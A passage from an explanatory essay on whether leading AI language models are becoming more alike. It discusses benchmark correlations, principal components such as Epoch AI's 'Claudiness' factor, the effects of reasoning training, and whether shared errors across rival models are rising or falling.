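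Agreement on management clarity, a more subjective score, rose from 0.68 to 0.73, but neither company's newer model was closer to a traditional measure of evasive language than its older one. The models might be converging on a shared opinion, or the traditional measure might be a poor one. The rise is small, and the comparison covers only two companies.

### One general ability or different profiles

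Benchmark scores also show how models differ. If models differed only in overall ability, one number per model would predict all its scores. Specialisation by developers would require a second or third number. Researchers test this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

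Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component in benchmark scores, which reflects that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. A second component was only just larger than random data would produce. Its heaviest weights were positive for agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a job over many steps, and negative for vision and mathematics. Epoch named it after Claude. A related analysis by Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

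These correlations may overstate how similar current models' profiles are. According to Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated*, data spanning several years push correlations up, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two models from 2023 score 30% and 40% on a coding test and 40% and 30% on a mathematics test, while two models from 2026 score 80% and 90% on coding and 90% and 80% on mathematics. Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at mathematics, but the rank correlation between the tests across all four models is +0.6.

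The number of components also depends on the models in the sample. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project that measures the abilities AI tasks require, notes that earlier studies found one, two or three factors. It attributes the disagreement partly to the changing population of models and partly to benchmark sets that cover too few kinds of task.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied change over time by treating 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. "G" is the general factor. If it has weakened, as the title implies, models now differ more in what they are good at and less in overall ability. The sample averages only five or six models per year, so any estimate of when the factor rose or fell must be rough.

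At least one developer's models have a lasting profile of strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude models' results in each subject with their overall score on Epoch's index. In most generations, including recent ones, the models did better on software engineering than their overall score predicted. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored within one point of their overall score. Epoch measures performance relative to other models, so Claude's advantage in coding could shrink because rivals improved, even if its own coding ability kept rising.

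Comparing models' score profiles does not show whether they make the same mistakes. Two models might both score 70% on mathematics and 80% on coding but miss entirely different questions. One model might also be much better than another at coding, even if the weaker model fails every problem the stronger one fails, in the same way.

### Reasoning training

Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, developers have trained their leading models to work through a problem at length before answering, usually with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. This training could make rival models less alike, because the reward depends only on the final answer, which models can reach by different routes, and because each developer chooses its own practice tasks. It could also make them more alike if those tasks overlap or if developers train on a rival's written reasoning.

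The large error studies can't show which effect is stronger because they include almost no reasoning models. Goel and colleagues tested none, the HELM set in Kim and colleagues' study has none, and the résumé experiment includes only one, OpenAI's o1-mini. Reinforcement learning changed little in Begin and colleagues' Tulu experiment, but that experiment compared only copies of one model.

*The One-Word Census* reports that DeepSeek's V3.2, trained with a new reinforcement learning recipe, gave a wider range of answers than its predecessors. An earlier update to DeepSeek-V3 kept the same base model and changed only the post-training, drawing on the methods and reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Comparisons like these hold pretraining fixed, and they suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably narrow a model's answers. But one company's models answering one-word questions are weak evidence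 for a general rule.

Researchers could run a better experiment with existing models. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base, and Alibaba's Qwen family includes models with and without reasoning training. Researchers could measure how many errors V3 shares with a Qwen model that lacks reasoning training, then repeat the comparison with the reasoning versions of both on the same cleaned set of questions. The difference would show how reasoning training changed shared errors. They would need to adjust for the reasoning models' higher accuracy and choose Qwen versions that Alibaba had not trained on DeepSeek's text.

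### The case for a rise

The best evidence that models grew more alike is Patel and colleagues' series, because it follows models by date and compares only those from rival companies. The distance between models fell most on a test that explicitly asks for unusual ideas, where one would least expect them to converge. Qiu and colleagues, who are sceptical that models are growing more alike, also found that the overall meaning of answers converged.

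The likely causes of similarity also grew stronger over this period. Model-written text spread on the web, some developers probably trained on their rivals' outputs, and open-weight designs became more alike until about 2024. More accurate models tend to share more errors. If that also holds across years, leading models should make more similar errors now than in 2023, because they are much more accurate.

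That last step is the weakest, because the link comes from models of different sizes that were available at about the same time, and Jo and colleagues showed that question difficulty can account for much of the measured agreement. Faulty questions and persistent common misconceptions would also raise agreement over time. A rise in error similarity is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

### The case for a fall

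In 2020 there was only one choice for the best language model. By 2026 at least three developers were at the frontier and several more were close behind, most of them pretraining their own models. Even if any two rivals are now slightly more alike than two rivals were in 2023, the market contains more independent sources of answers.

The models themselves may also have diverged. In Qiu and colleagues' study, most of the measures that changed showed models becoming less alike, and attention designs have become more varied since 2024. Claude has remained strong in software engineering through several generations. In Nogueira and colleagues' coding experiment, the stronger models shared fewer failures.

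More accurate models also make fewer errors, so they have fewer to share. If two models are each wrong on 13% of questions, they can't both be wrong on more than 13%, however alike they are. If each is wrong on 65%, even two independent models would both be wrong on about 42%. The chance that two leading models give the same wrong answer has therefore very probably fallen since 2023 on questions that both generations of models have attempted. But this fall comes from greater accuracy, and it offers little protection on the new and harder problems people now use these models for.

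The evidence for growing similarity is stronger for what models write than for the mistakes they make. Two series of measurements over time show the broad content of models' answers converging, although the wording and finer detail may be moving apart. No such series exists for the mistakes of leading models, and each indirect sign that their mistakes are becoming more alike could be explained without the models having become more closely related.
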